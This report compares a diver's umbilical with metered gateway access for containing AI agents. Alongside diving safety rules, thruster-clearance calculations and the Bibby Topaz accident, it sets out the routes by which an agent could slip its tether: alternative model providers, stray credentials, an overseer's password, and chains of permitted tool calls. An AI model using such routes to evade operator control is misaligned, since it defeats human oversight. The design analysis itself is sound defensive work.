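# Tethered supply as a containment design for AI agents: lessons from the diver's umbilical

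## The diver's umbilical and the AI agent's metered access

In surface-supplied diving, the diver breathes gas through a hose from a ship, a platform or the shore. The hose and other lines form a single bundle, the umbilical, and the crew at the surface controls what flows through it. An AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop that plans, calls tools and acts on the results, also depends on what others provide. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, pays for the model, rents the machine and holds the passwords. If all of these reach the agent only through a line that the operator can meter and close, the agent is tethered to the operator much as a diver is tethered to the dive crew.

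The comparison between a diver's umbilical and an AI agent's metered access is original to this report and does not come from the diving rules or a published AI design. It is useful only to the extent that it holds despite the differences between the two.

### Surface-supplied diving

The usual alternative is scuba, in which divers carry their gas with them. *Commercial Diving Operations* (1977), part of the US electronic Code of Federal Regulations, defines scuba as a diving mode "independent of surface supply". WorkSafe New Zealand's *use and maintenance of a divers hose in occupational diving* explains that a scuba diver's hoses run only from the cylinder to the mouthpiece regulator, the inflator and the pressure gauge. An umbilical runs from the surface to the helmet or full face mask, and it normally also carries some mix of communication, video, lighting, electrical and hot water lines.

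A scuba diver has to watch the gauge and turn back before the air runs out. A surface-supplied diver breathes from a compressor or a rack of large cylinders, can work for hours, and has someone else watching the supply. The rules in the eCFR partly reflect this difference. They require scuba divers to wear a cylinder gauge that they can read themselves, while on all other dives the surface crew must be able to read the diver's depth. They allow scuba down to 130 feet of seawater (about 40 metres) and surface-supplied air down to 190 feet, or 220 feet if the diver starts back up within 30 minutes of leaving the surface.

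Offshore contractors are stricter. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA, 2019) rules out scuba entirely in its code of practice for offshore diving because scuba has inherent limitations. The code has no direct legal force, but IMCA expects that many courts would accept it as a standard of safe practice where there are no local regulations. IMCA has since published revision 3.3 of the code (IMCA, 2025), but the team sizes and duties below come from the 2019 edition.

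But the umbilical limits the diver's movement. The diver can go no further than the hose reaches, has to drag its weight through the current, and may snag it on wreckage. The hose also needs a crew to tend it.

The main hose in the bundle carries breathing gas and joins the helmet at a non-return valve. Without the valve, if the hose burst near the surface, the gas in the helmet would rush back up it and the surrounding water would squeeze the diver into the helmet. A cable carries voice, and a strong line lets the crew haul the diver in. The line clips to the diver's harness so that it doesn't pull on the helmet. Hot water keeps the diver warm in cold seas, and on deep jobs a return hose may bring exhaled helium back up, since helium is expensive. The crew measures depth with the pneumofathometer, a narrow hose that is open at the diver's end. They blow gas down it until the water is out,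 shut the valve, and read the pressure left in the line, which matches the water pressure at the open end.

At the surface, the umbilical connects to the gas panel, a board with valves and gauges for each diver. The supervisor may run the panel when the gas is plain air; a dedicated operator usually takes over when somebody has to adjust the mixture during the dive. The diver normally has no valve that closes the main supply, but does control the valve on the bailout gas, a small independent cylinder for use if the umbilical fails. IMCA also wants an oxygen analyser with an alarm on each diver's line, downstream of the last supply valve, so that it samples the gas the diver is about to breathe, whatever the tank is supposed to contain. The crew has to arrange the supply so that a cut in one diver's hose does not interrupt another diver's gas.

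IMCA requires at least five people for an air dive: a supervisor, a working diver, a standby diver and a tender for each of the two divers. Four of the five stay out of the water.

The tender lets out the umbilical and takes it in. In an older edition of the U.S. Navy's diving manual, tenders check the helmet, harness and non-return valve before the dive and keep a hand on the umbilical as they help the diver to the water. The standby diver waits beside the water, dressed and equipped except for the mask or helmet. On deeper jobs, the divers may travel to the work site in a bell, a compartment that also serves as a refuge. The umbilical then has two stages, from the ship to the bell and from the bell to the diver. One member of the team, the bellman, stays inside the bell as the standby diver.

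The diving supervisor is in charge. Under the IMCA code, only the supervisor can order a dive to start, but the ship's master, the client's representative and several others can tell the supervisor to end one. The supervisor must be able to hear the diver's voice and breathing at all times, even while someone else is talking to the diver, and must be able to cut everyone else off the line. Supervisors may not take on more than they could personally control in an emergency.

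The US rules add the diver to the people who can stop the work. Under the eCFR, the working part of a dive must end when the diver asks, when the diver fails to answer a signal correctly, when the voice link fails and the crew cannot quickly restore it, or when the diver starts on reserve gas. The last two conditions stop the work when the tether is damaged, even if plenty of gas is left.

The umbilical has four functions. It supplies the diver. Its length limits the diver's range, which the crew can use to keep the diver away from a known hazard. It carries communication in both directions. It also guides divers, since a diver in black water can follow it back and a standby diver can follow it down to find a casualty. Combining these functions in one bundle is convenient, but it means a single cut can end all four.

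But the surface supplies some things only when the diver needs them. Under the eCFR rules, a hand-held power tool gets no power from the surface until the diver asks for it. For welding, a crew member in voice contact with the diver tends the current switch and keeps it off except while the diver is welding.

### What an AI agent runs on

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make it an agent, a developer puts it inside an ordinary program, here called the wrapper. The wrapper sends the model a task, a list of tools (such as running a command, reading a file, searching the web, or sending an email), and the format for requesting each one. The model's reply either finishes the task or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the wrapper runs it, adds the result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps,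 until the model stops requesting tools or something stops the wrapper.

The resending makes long runs expensive. Suppose the opening instructions take *s* tokens (the word fragments in which providers count and price text) and every step adds *k* more. Over *n* steps the model then has to read

*ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *s* at 2,000 and *k* at 1,000, a run of 50 steps comes to about 1.3 million tokens and a run of 100 steps to about 5.2 million. Twice the steps cost nearly four times the reading. In practice providers discount text that the model has recently processed, and wrappers shorten old transcripts, so bills climb more slowly than this. But a cap on steps is still a poor substitute for a cap on tokens, much as a cap on the length of a dive would tell the crew little about how hard the diver is breathing.

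Model calls are the closest thing an agent has to a diver's breathing gas, because the agent can't take another step without them. It also uses tools, a network connection, credentials, and processor time and memory on whatever machine runs its commands. A credential is a key or token that lets its holder use a service, such as a mailbox or a cloud account.

An operator who wants control over these can put a gateway in the way, a service outside the agent through which its model and tool calls pass, and which can refuse them. It works a little differently for each kind of supply:

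- For model calls, the gateway keeps the provider's key and gives the agent a key that works only at the gateway. It counts the tokens in each call. Once the operator closes the line, the agent gets an error message in place of a reply.
- For tools, the gateway counts calls and can check what is in them, for example which folder the agent wants to delete or whom it wants to email. The operator can withdraw one tool in the middle of a run and leave the rest.
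- For the network, the operator sends all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint with a list of permitted addresses. The checkpoint measures the traffic and can drop all of it.
- For credentials, the gateway can attach the real key to a request after the request has left the agent, so that the agent never holds it. Failing that, it can issue a token that expires within minutes. Closing this line means revoking the key at the service that accepts it.
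- Processor time is the odd one out, because a program does not send its arithmetic through a gateway. The operator has to set the limit on the machine itself, where the operating system can cap processors, memory and running time and can kill the process.

The operator can also add a budget to any of these, limiting the tokens, calls, time or money the agent may use. The budget is binding only if something other than the agent enforces it.

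Metered access works as a tether only if the agent has no other source of supply. A diver at 50 metres has no other air to breathe, and nobody on the ship had to arrange that. An agent on a machine with open internet access has other supplies, such as a second model provider, a free computing service, or a key left in a configuration file. The operator has to create that isolation by blocking the other routes and keeping stray credentials out of reach.

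### The four functions side by side

| Function | Diver's umbilical | AI agent's counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Breathing gas, heat and tool power | Model calls, processor time, tools | Good on metering, weak on stakes: loss of gas can kill, loss of model calls halts a program |
| Limit on range | Length of hose paid out | Permitted addresses; credentials that open only some services | Weak: permissions have gaps, and a copied credential works away from the line |
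| Communication | Two-way voice; audible breathing | Messages; the gateway's record of calls | Partial: the record shows what the agent requested, not why |
| Route home | The diver follows the hose back; the standby diver follows it down | A saved state to restart from; reversal of changes | Weakest: the agent has no place to return to, and some acts stay done |

The comparison in the range row is weaker than it looks. The length of the hose is a single limit that keeps the diver from everything beyond it, including hazards nobody thought of. An operator has to list an agent's permissions one by one. If the agent may send email, it can also have effects through anyone who reads its messages and is willing to act on them, and a list of permitted addresses doesn't show how far those effects extend.

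The comparison is harder to judge for communication. A diver's breathing is informative partly because the diver does not compose it. The closest equivalent for an agent is probably the record of its calls, errors and spending, which the gateway collects whether or not the agent mentions them. The agent's written account of what it is doing is more like a diver's speech, which is useful but can be wrong.

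The agent's four functions are also separate settings on separate systems rather than one bundle, so they can fail separately. For example, an agent may keep getting model calls while the logging is down. Separation also lets an operator cut an agent's network access and leave the model running, so that the agent can still report what it was doing. A dive crew can shut off a diver's welding torch in the same way, but it can't do this with the diver's breathing gas.

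The first difference between the two tethers is that the umbilical is life support. The surface crew has a duty to keep the gas flowing, and both the crew and the diver want the hose intact. The eCFR rules require a primary supply that will last the whole planned dive, including decompression, the slow ascent that lets dissolved gas leave the body without forming bubbles. When a supervisor ends a dive, the gas therefore stays on until the diver is out. Nothing in those rules lets a crew close the gas to make a diver obey. A crew that wants the work to stop can talk to the diver, switch off the tool or haul in the line. The employer may not expose a diver to raised pressure against the diver's will, except to complete decompression or treatment.

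Metered access exists in large part so that an agent's operator can cut the supply to control the agent. The operator might do this because the budget ran out or because the agent did something alarming, and can usually restart the agent afterwards. The model is unchanged on the provider's servers, and if the wrapper saved the transcript and files, a new run can continue from them. For most of what an agent consumes, a diver's welding current is therefore a better guide than breathing gas, because the current is off by default and someone switches it on when the work needs it.

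An agent that loses its supply while moving records between two databases may leave both with errors that a restart doesn't fix, and a restart can't reverse a payment that has already gone out. In such cases, the operator may have good reason to keep the supply on a little longer or to plan the cut carefully. The operator owes that care to the people whose records and money are affected, not to the agent.

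## How umbilical length is limited near a ship's thrusters

Many diving ships stay over the work site by dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the ship's thrusters to counter wind and current. Thrusters are propellers that can push the ship in any direction. Because no anchors hold the ship, the thrusters have to keep running while divers are in the water. The blades can draw in a diver who comes too close, or catch the umbilical and pull the diver in. Crews guard against this by giving the diver an umbilical too short to reach the thrusters.

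Other precautions are less dependable than limiting the umbilical's length. Under IMCA's *Diving Operations from Vessels Operating in Dynamically Positioned Mode* (2008), the ship's master may shut down individual thrusters for a dive, but this leaves the ship less able to hold its position. Some thrusters have guards to keep out large debris, but these may not protect a diver or a hose.

Shutting down a propeller also depends on people doing it correctly. *Report on the investigation of a hazardous diving incident involving MV Norma* (2009), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes a failed shutdown in June 2008. The crane barge Norma lay at anchor in the Dover Strait, and her master confirmed on a form that the engines were isolated. An officer had turned a switch on the bridge to "off", but the switch controlled only the pitch of the blades, and the propellers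 kept turning. The tide swept the diver's umbilical into one of them, and the crew on deck couldn't hold on to it. The propeller pulled the diver to about 3 metres from the blades before the chief engineer stopped the motors. The diver, by then on bailout gas, cut himself free and surfaced unhurt. MAIB's *Flyer to the Shipping Industry* (2009) advises crews to use physical barriers where possible, such as removing fuses.

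Physical barriers can fail too. IMCA's *Near-miss* (2005) describes a case in which the crew of a lift boat, a vessel that raises itself on legs, locked the propeller shaft with a pipe wrench and chain. The lock failed for unknown reasons. Although the propeller turned slowly, it pulled in more than 20 metres of umbilical in under a minute and then severed it. The diver surfaced unharmed.

Neither vessel was using dynamic positioning, but in both cases nothing stopped the umbilical from reaching the propeller. Limiting the umbilical's length prevents this whether or not the blades are turning.

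### Working out the length

The current method is in IMCA's *Guidance on diving umbilical management* (2024), which first came out in May 2023 and combines material from the 2008 guidance and IMCA's *Guidance for Diving Supervisors* (2016). The safety margins used here are in both older documents, and a crew planning a dive today would check them against the new one.

The crew first needs a diagram of the hazards for their ship. It must show the bell or basket at 10-metre depth intervals, with the distance from each position to the nearest thruster, measured from the centre of the bell to the thruster's outermost moving part. It must also show propellers, seawater intakes and anything else under the hull that could foul a line.

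That distance has to be the true one through the water. A plan of the ship gives only the horizontal distance, *a*. If the thruster is *b* metres above the bell, the true distance *c* follows from Pythagoras:

*c*² = *a*² + *b*²

Suppose a thruster is 16 metres forward of the bell and 12 metres to one side, so it is 20 metres away horizontally. If it is also 30 metres above the bell, the distance between them is √(20² + 30²), or about 36 metres. IMCA requires the crew to physically restrain the umbilical so that it can't come within 5 metres of the hazard, which leaves the diver 31 metres of line.

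A basket lowered over the side hangs in a different place from one lowered through the middle of the ship, so the crew has to measure from where the basket will hang. IMCA's 2023 announcement of the new guidance, *Guidelines for DP diving operations and diving umbilical management*, describes the new formulas as the first in the industry's guidance to model the three-dimensional problem accurately.

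The allowed length changes with depth. In the same illustration, with the thruster still 20 metres away on the plan, the results are as follows, with line lengths rounded down to whole metres:

| Thruster's height above the bell | True distance | Diver's line | Standby diver's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 22.4 m | 17 m | 19 m |
| 20 m | 28.3 m | 23 m | 25 m |
| 30 m | 36.1 m | 31 m | 33 m |
| 40 m | 44.7 m | 39 m | 41 m |

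For many bell dives, crews customarily used a 30-metre umbilical. IMCA calls that figure "entirely arbitrary", an average from a number of past operations. With the thruster 10 metres above the bell, a 30-metre umbilical would reach it with more than 7 metres to spare.

Bailout gas also limits umbilical length. A diver who loses the main supply has to get back to the bell on bailout gas alone, and a cylinder lasts for less time at greater depth because each breath uses more gas. The safe length can therefore be shorter than the thruster calculation allows. IMCA's general advice is to keep the umbilical as short as the job permits.

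The standby diver's line is 2 metres longer because a rescuer may have to reach a casualty at the end of the working line. A line of equal length would only just reach that point by the straightest route, leaving no slack for swimming round an obstacle or getting hold of the casualty. But the extra length uses up part of the margin. In the 36-metre example, the standby diver can reach 33 metres, which is 3 metres from the thruster and the closest IMCA allows. If the two divers start from different places, the crew has to calculate each line separately, and the working diver may end up with less line.

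The calculation assumes that the ship holds its position, so it doesn't protect a diver whose ship drifts away and drags the umbilical along, as the Bibby Topaz did in 2012.

### Marking and tending the line

Once the crew knows the length, it must be able to see how much line is out. IMCA calls for marks at least every 10 metres, and many companies put them every 5. In one common scheme, a turn of black tape stands for 10 metres and a turn of red tape for 5, so two black turns and a red one mean 25 metres. If the tapes also differ in width, divers can read them by touch in dark water.

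The marks are only useful if they are right. IMCA's *Incorrect measurement and markings on divers umbilical* (2021) describes a dive that the crew stopped because the colours of the marks did not match the contractor's manual. When they measured the line, they found that the zero point was wrong as well. The manual put zero at the diver's end of the gas hose, but somebody had measured from the D ring, a fitting further up the line. Every mark was therefore too far along, probably by a small amount, and the crew would have let out more hose than the marks showed.

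Nobody was hurt. The supervisor and the divers had known the colours were wrong but did nothing about it, and it was unclear who was supposed to check them. IMCA's own audit document required marks at regular intervals but did not require a check of their accuracy, so a badly marked umbilical could have passed. The company involved recommended laying every umbilical beside a 50-metre tape measure during an audit. It also suggested posting a notice where the tender stands, showing the marking system and the distance to the nearest thruster.

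During the dive, the tender, the diver and the bellman should all watch the marks and tell the supervisor if anything looks wrong. IMCA also advises keeping some spare umbilical lightly tied off in the bell, where the bellman can release it but a diver at the work site can't. The bellman may have to exceed the planned length in an emergency.

### Work beyond the limit

The limit puts some jobs out of reach. The ship can't always move closer, because the work may lie beneath a platform's overhang, a bridge or a flare tower. In an example from IMCA, the basket is 17 metres from a thruster and the job is 18 metres from the basket. The 5-metre margin leaves the diver 12 metres of line, which is 6 metres too short.

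IMCA's solution is an in-water tending point, which in its simplest form is a hoop or frame that the crew lowers from a crane between the basket and the job. The diver swims through it, and the crew fixes the umbilical at the frame so that only a set length can extend past it. In the example, the frame hangs 8 metres from the basket and 20 metres from the thruster. The diver uses 8 metres of line to reach the frame and 10 more to reach the job, so the diver can't come closer than 10 metres to the thruster.

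If *A* is the distance from the basket to the thruster, *B* from the basket to the frame, *C* from the frame to the diver and *D* from the frame to the thruster, the rule is:

*B* + 2 ≤ *C* ≤ (the smaller of *A* and *D*) − 5

Here, *C* must be between 10 and 12 metres. The lower bound lets the diver swim straight back to the basket in an emergency while the line is still fixed at the frame. The upper bound accounts for the basket's distance as well as the frame's, partly because the crew may have to move or lift the frame during a rescue.

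Under these bounds, a well-placed frame can extend the diver's reach from 12 metres to at most 22 when the basket is 17 metres from the thruster. For anything further away, the crew has to move the ship or find another way to do the job. Using the frame also makes the diver dependent on it. In the example, the diver has 18 metres of line out and the thruster is 17 metres from the basket, so only the frame keeps the diver away from the thruster.

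A long line also has more slack for the current to carry. IMCA's *Near-miss* (2016) describes a diver who had gone through a hoop to an oil platform and was pulling through about 23 metres of line, enough to reach a job in the middle of the structure. A loop formed below him, and the current carried it towards a pipe discharging seawater full of air bubbles. The rising bubbles lifted the loop around the pipe. The operators had to shut down the platform before anyone could free the line. Both divers got back to the bell safely.

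The planners had listed the pipe as a hazard but thought of the bubbles as a nuisance. They had also set safe distances without allowing for how far the slack could drift. If a diver is 10 metres from the bell with 31 metres of line out, a loop of slack can reach 20.5 metres from the bell, about twice as far as the diver. A safe distance based on the diver's planned position doesn't account for this loop. The thruster rule does, because no part of a 31-metre line can be more than 31 metres from the point where the crew holds it.

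Similar incidents still happen. IMCA's *Diver lifted off seabed* (2025) describes how a loop of a diver's umbilical caught on the weight hanging beneath a second bell. When the supervisor raised that bell, it lifted the diver 4 or 5 metres off the seabed. The diver lost no supply and was unhurt. The crew had not recognised that an umbilical passing so close to the other bell could snag on its weight.

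### Setting limits for an agent

An AI agent's equivalent of the customary 30-metre hose is a standard set of permissions, which an operator gives to every agent because it is already set up and rarely gets in the way. A dive crew would start from the hazard instead. For an agent that corrects customers' addresses, the operator would first list what must not happen, such as the agent deleting the customer records or emailing every customer, and then check what would keep the access the agent needs from leading to each of these. An agent that edits a copy of the database, with a person approving the changes before they go live, is further from deleting the records than one that edits the live database, even if both use the same tools. The right limits may also change with the next job, just as a diver's limit changes when the bell moves.

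The operator also has to measure the limit. A settings page, like the tape on the hose, shows what somebody intended. To find out what the agent can do, someone should try to open the live database or contact an outside address from the machine where the agent runs. The test should use the agent's own credentials, because an administrator's access may differ from the agent's.

The overseer, whether a person or another program, needs more reach than the agent. If the agent can start servers, the overseer has to be able to find and shut down every one of them, including any in a part of the cloud account that nobody normally checks. As with the standby diver, this extra reach brings the overseer closer to the hazard, because an overseer with permission to delete any server could delete the wrong one. An agent that finds the overseer's password also gets the same access, whereas a diver can't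 borrow the standby diver's extra 2 metres. The operator therefore has to keep that password off any machine the agent can read.

The comparison is weakest on distance, because a sequence of permitted tool calls has no physical length to limit. Suppose an agent may save files in a shared folder, and every night another program runs any script in that folder with administrator rights. A script the agent saves there could delete the live database, even though saving a file looks harmless. Setting permissions separately for each service, as the RSIGym system for research agents does, doesn't by itself limit what an agent can do by combining them.

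An operator could map such routes and count the steps in the shortest one. The count would help compare two designs, but it would not give a margin like the diver's 5 metres. One new permission can cut a route from six steps to two, whereas a diver's new tool does not change the 36 metres to a thruster. Extra steps also do little to stop an agent that can take thousands of them, and the map would include only the routes that somebody has thought of.

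Operators would probably do better to look for something that every route to a particular harm requires. If deleting live records requires one particular credential, the operator can withhold it from the agent and from every program that acts on the agent's files. This blocks even the routes to deletion that nobody has mapped, but it doesn't protect against a harm that the operator never wrote down.

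## The Bibby Topaz accident of 2012: a severed umbilical

On 18 September 2012, two divers from the diving ship Bibby Topaz were working about 90 metres down at an oil field in the North Sea when the ship's dynamic positioning system failed and it drifted away. The umbilical of one diver, Chris Lemons, caught on a steel structure and broke. Lemons spent more than half an hour without any supply from the ship, but survived.

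The divers were in saturation, which means they lived for weeks in chambers on the ship, at the pressure of the working depth, and travelled to work in a bell. Their bodies had absorbed all the gas they could hold at that pressure, so they had to decompress only once, at the end. Because safe decompression took 78 hours, Lemons couldn't swim to the surface when his line broke. His only place of safety was the bell, which hung from the drifting ship.

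### The night of the accident

The fullest official account is IMCA's *Serious DP diving incident*, a safety notice from January 2013 that names neither the ship nor the divers. Lemons and his colleague Dave Yuasa were operating valves inside a drilling template, a steel frame on the seabed through which a rig drills wells. The first alarms sounded at 22:10, according to *INCIDENT TIMELINE*, a post on the gCaptain maritime forum. The officer at the positioning desk gave an amber alert and soon afterwards a red one. The diving supervisor immediately told both divers to return to the bell.

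They had climbed out of the template when the ship began to drift east in winds of 30 to 35 knots. Lemons's umbilical snagged on a transponder bucket, a holder for an acoustic beacon, on the west face of the template. The umbilical was only 27 metres long, and it snapped at 22:13. This cut off his gas, hot water, light and voice contact, and he opened the valve to his bailout gas.

The most detailed account of what Lemons did next is *How to Survive 33 min after the Umbilical of a Saturation Diver* (Dreyer, Deussen and colleagues, 2022), a medical case report based partly on phone calls with him. He landed on his back on the seabed in the dark. He found the template again and climbed about 5 metres to its roof, where rescuers were more likely to find him.

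Yuasa had reached the bell. On the ship, the engineers found that the thrusters were sound and the fault was in the control system. The master and chief officer took manual control of the thrusters and steered back towards the template. The crew switched the positioning system off and on again, and it then worked normally. A remotely operated vehicle found Lemons 22 minutes after his umbilical broke. He waved at its camera, but three minutes later he had stopped moving.

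Once the ship was back in place, Yuasa swam out and brought Lemons to the bell. When his helmet came off at 22:46, Lemons was unconscious and blue in the face, and his breathing was slow and shallow. He revived after two mouth-to-mouth breaths. Doctors found no lasting injury, and three weeks later he was on another diving job.

The accounts differ on some numbers. IMCA gives the drift as 240 metres, while Offshore Energy's *Bibby Reconstructs North Sea Diving Incident*, an article about a film by the ship's owner, gives 190. Dreyer and colleagues count 33 minutes from the break to the removal of the helmet, Offshore Energy gives 40, and Lemons's slides for a talk, NIBA's *Last Breath*, give 41. The counts may start or stop at different events. The Navigator's *DP system failure on diving support vessel leads to serious incident* (2024) reports that the master steered by Lemons's locator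 beacon. This detail is more doubtful, because IMCA mentions no beacon in its account of the rescue and lists beacons among the equipment to consider afterwards.

### Why the thrusters stopped

The positioning computers sent commands to the thrusters, and received readings of heading, wind and position, through interface modules in cabinets. All of this data travelled over a bus, a shared line on which devices take turns to send. The bus jammed, and the control system did not detect the jam. Investigators found a loose fuse connection and several earthing faults in one cabinet, but no definite cause.

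The ship's bus was supposed to be redundant, but a single module with access to both buses can block both if it keeps trying to send. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described this weakness in its *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* (2013) and considered a single fault of this kind the probable cause of the accident. The ship's system was class 2 under international guidelines, which call for at least two independent computer systems and say that shared data links should not be able to bring down both. HSE told makers and operators to check their own systems for the same weakness. It added that other layouts, such as a pair of star networks, may not need a shared line.

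When the modules lost contact with the computers, they went into a failsafe condition, as designed, and set the thruster commands to a fixed value, which on this ship was zero thrust. According to IMCA, this was "in accordance with the classification requirements", the rules under which inspectors certify a ship. The computers also stopped receiving heading and position signals, so they could not have steered the ship anyway.

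Zero thrust stopped the Bibby Topaz's propellers and left the ship to drift in the wind. This was dangerous because two divers were on short lines beside a steel frame. Zero thrust is a reasonable setting for a thruster considered alone, because a thruster stuck at full power could drive the ship into a platform and a turning propeller endangers anyone in the water nearby. A ship in open water with nobody below can often drift for a while without harm.

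Another fixed value might not have been better. If the modules had held the last command, the thrusters might have balanced the wind briefly, then pushed the wrong way as the ship turned. Driving the thrusters by hand did work, but the crew had only about three minutes to arrange that before the umbilical broke. A shorter umbilical protects a diver from the thrusters, but it would have given the crew even less time.

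### How long bailout gas lasts

Bailout gas runs out faster at depth because the gas in each breath is denser. At a depth of *d* metres the pressure in bar is roughly

*P* = 1 + *d*/10

and a reserve of *V* litres, measured at surface pressure, lasts a diver who breathes *r* litres a minute for

*t* = *V*/(*rP*) minutes.

At 91 metres the pressure is about 10 bar. A diver who would breathe 40 litres a minute at the surface therefore uses about 400 litres of the reserve every minute, and 2,400 litres last six minutes. At 10 metres, where the pressure is 2 bar, the same gas lasts 30 minutes. (A 12-litre cylinder at 200 bar holds 2,400 litres, though the diver can't use the last of it, because gas stops flowing when the cylinder is down to the pressure of the water.)

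IMCA's code of practice says that the reserve should be large enough for the diver to reach a place of safety. A more exact rule, which ties the reserve to the diver's reach, is in IMCA's *DESIGN for Saturation (Bell) Diving Systems* (2014), a checklist for auditing equipment. The cylinder must normally hold one minute of gas for every 10 metres of horizontal distance from the bell, at the depth of the dive and at no less than 40 litres a minute. For a distance of *L* metres, this comes to

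*V* = 40 × *P* × *L*/10 = 4*PL* litres.

At 10 bar, each extra metre of reach needs another 40 litres of reserve. IMCA has since amended the wording on endurance slightly for clarity, according to the version history in its *DESIGN for saturation (bell) diving systems* (2024).

The table applies the 2014 rule to a reserve of 2,400 litres. The greatest distances are theoretical, because the thrusters or the job would usually set a lower limit.

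| Depth | Pressure | Gas used per minute | Endurance | Greatest distance from the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 bar | 80 litres | 30 min | 300 m |
| 30 m | 4 bar | 160 litres | 15 min | 150 m |
| 50 m | 6 bar | 240 litres | 10 min | 100 m |
| 90 m | 10 bar | 400 litres | 6 min | 60 m |
| 190 m | 20 bar | 800 litres | 3 min | 30 m |

For Lemons's 27-metre line, the rule gives 2.7 minutes, or 1,080 litres of gas. He probably carried several times that amount. But the rule covers a return to a bell that is still where the diver left it, and his was up to 240 metres away. For a distance of 190 to 240 metres, the rule gives 7,600 to 9,600 litres for a diver who knows which way to swim, and Lemons was in the dark with no line to follow.

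Norwegian guidelines set a minimum time instead. According to *COBRA*, a brochure from the diving equipment maker JFD, they require ten minutes of emergency gas at 62.5 litres a minute, which is closer to a diver's breathing rate during hard work. At 91 metres that is about 6,250 litres, regardless of the umbilical's length.

### Why Lemons survived

The press and a documentary film reported that Lemons had only five minutes of gas, which would have left him with nothing to breathe for about 28 minutes. Dreyer and colleagues dispute the five-minute figure. They write that he carried two 12-litre bottles at 300 bar, which held about 7,000 litres of usable gas. This would have lasted 13 minutes if he was working hard, and longer once he lay still.

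Their total of about 7,000 litres of gas only just covers the 33 minutes. They estimate that he used about 6,000 litres in the first 15 minutes, while he panicked and then climbed the template. That leaves 1,000 litres for the last 18 minutes, or about 5.6 litres a minute at depth. They assume he used 5 litres a minute while unconscious, but he was awake for up to ten of those 18 minutes and waved at one point.

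The bottles may also have been smaller than they believe. Maritime Professional's *JFD Debuts Bailout Rebreather System to Safeguard Divers Lives* (2016) gives a conventional pair of 300-bar bottles only seven minutes at 120 metres. At a breathing rate of 40 to 62.5 litres a minute, and allowing for the pressure at that depth, that implies 3,600 to 5,700 litres of gas. If Lemons had a conventional set, he would have run out of gas well before Yuasa reached him.

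A popular explanation for Lemons's survival, which he has suggested too, is that he had been breathing gas so rich in oxygen that his body had stored enough to keep him alive. The Diving Medical Advisory Committee (DMAC), an independent group of diving doctors, assessed this idea in general terms in its guidance note DMAC 04, *Oxygen Content in Open Circuit Bail-out Bottles for Heliox Saturation Diving* (2016). The committee writes that the gain in survival time "can be considered marginal", because the extra oxygen dissolved in the body is small compared with what the body consumes. The figures in the case report agree with this. The extra oxygen dissolved in Lemons's blood came to about 0.2 litres, enough for a minute at most, and all the oxygen in his blood and body water would have lasted about seven minutes.

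DMAC's reasoning, however, covers only dissolved oxygen. Dreyer and colleagues also count the gas in Lemons's lungs and helmet, which brings the total to about 18 litres of oxygen, or 45 minutes at rest. That figure is an upper bound, because a person passes out well before using all the oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide builds up in a closed space. That gas may have given Lemons some extra minutes, but the dissolved oxygen cited in the popular story could not have sustained him for half an hour.

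The amount of oxygen in his bottles is also uncertain. Dreyer and colleagues put it at 14%, which at 10 bar gives a partial pressure (the share of the total pressure due to oxygen) of 1.4 bar. They appear to take this from the maximum recommended in the 2016 version of a DMAC note. The 1981 version was still in force in 2012, and it accepted higher levels for short periods.

DMAC set the maximum because too much oxygen under pressure can cause convulsions, which could kill a diver who is trying to get back to the bell. DMAC's workshop report *Improving Diver Safety* (2014) concluded that a high oxygen level helps only after the bailout gas has run out and the diver is unconscious. A mixture that might have helped Lemons after he lost consciousness could therefore have harmed him earlier.

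Dreyer and colleagues blame the cold for his loss of consciousness. They calculate that his core temperature fell to between 27 and 29 °C, mostly because he was breathing cold helium. This is hard to accept, because warming 7,000 litres of that gas from 5 to 37 °C takes roughly 200 kilojoules, and losing that much heat would cool a 95-kilogram man by less than 1 °C. He also lost heat through his suit, but they treat that as the smaller share. His blue face, his report that breathing had become harder, and his recovery after two breaths all fit a lack of oxygen at least as well. He may have had more gas than the press reported and still have nearly run out when Yuasa arrived.

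### What the industry changed

The manufacturer issued new firmware for the interface modules, which addressed the jammed bus but not other ways of losing position. ADCI (2013), a diving contractors' association, reported that another diving ship installed the new firmware in December 2012 and later drifted off position after its operator pressed the button that switches from automatic to manual control.

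The company that ran the Bibby Topaz also began a wider safety project. Its terms of reference, which IMCA published, included:

- locator beacons for divers
- larger or better bailout bottles, and rebreathers
- warmer undersuits, and extra life-support equipment on the seabed
- changes to the bell and the rescue gear, to help bring in an unconscious diver
- time for the crew to practise driving the ship by hand before divers go down

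Not everything on this list of things to study became a requirement, but some related changes reached IMCA's audit checklist. According to IMCA's (2021) summary of the revisions, contractors must now have and test a system for recovering an injured diver into the bell. The section on personal breathing equipment now covers rebreathers, and contractors must separately assess any safety-critical automated controls in the diving system. The summary doesn't attribute these changes to the accident. The assessment of automated controls also concerns diving plant, so a contractor could complete it without checking what the ship's thrusters do when their data link fails.

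A rebreather makes a diver's reserve gas last much longer at depth. An ordinary bailout set releases each breath into the water. At 91 metres, about 400 litres of gas a minute pass through the diver's lungs, while the body uses perhaps half a litre of oxygen. A rebreather catches the exhaled gas, removes the carbon dioxide and adds fresh gas. Norwegian divers were already using such sets by 2014. In 2016 JFD launched a newer one, the COBRA, with a stated endurance of 45 minutes at 120 metres. JFD says divers now need more reserve partly because umbilicals are longer. The stated endurance depends on full cylinders, and IMCA's *COBRA Bailout System* (2022) draws members' attention to JFD's figures for partly empty ones.

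The umbilical had also supplied Lemons with hot water, light and voice contact, which more breathing gas would not have replaced. Dreyer and colleagues recommend that divers carry their own light and a self-contained heater.

### Closing an agent's line in the middle of a job

An operator might set a gateway to refuse every call when it loses contact with the service that tracks its budgets. This is a sensible default for the gateway, as zero thrust is for a thruster, because no unmetered call can get through. Whether it is safe overall depends on what the agent was doing. Suppose the agent is moving an online shop to a new server and has already switched off the old one. If the gateway refuses all calls, the agent stops, the shop stays offline, and the new server keeps running up charges.

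The operator therefore has to choose the safe state for everything attached to the agent, including the systems it is changing, the programs it has started and the people who rely on them. The safe state can change during a job. Refusing all calls may be fine while the agent is reading files but harmful once it has switched off the old server. An ordinary script outside the agent could then turn the old server back on without using the model. The operator can test this by closing the gateway halfway through a trial run and checking whether customers can still use the shop.

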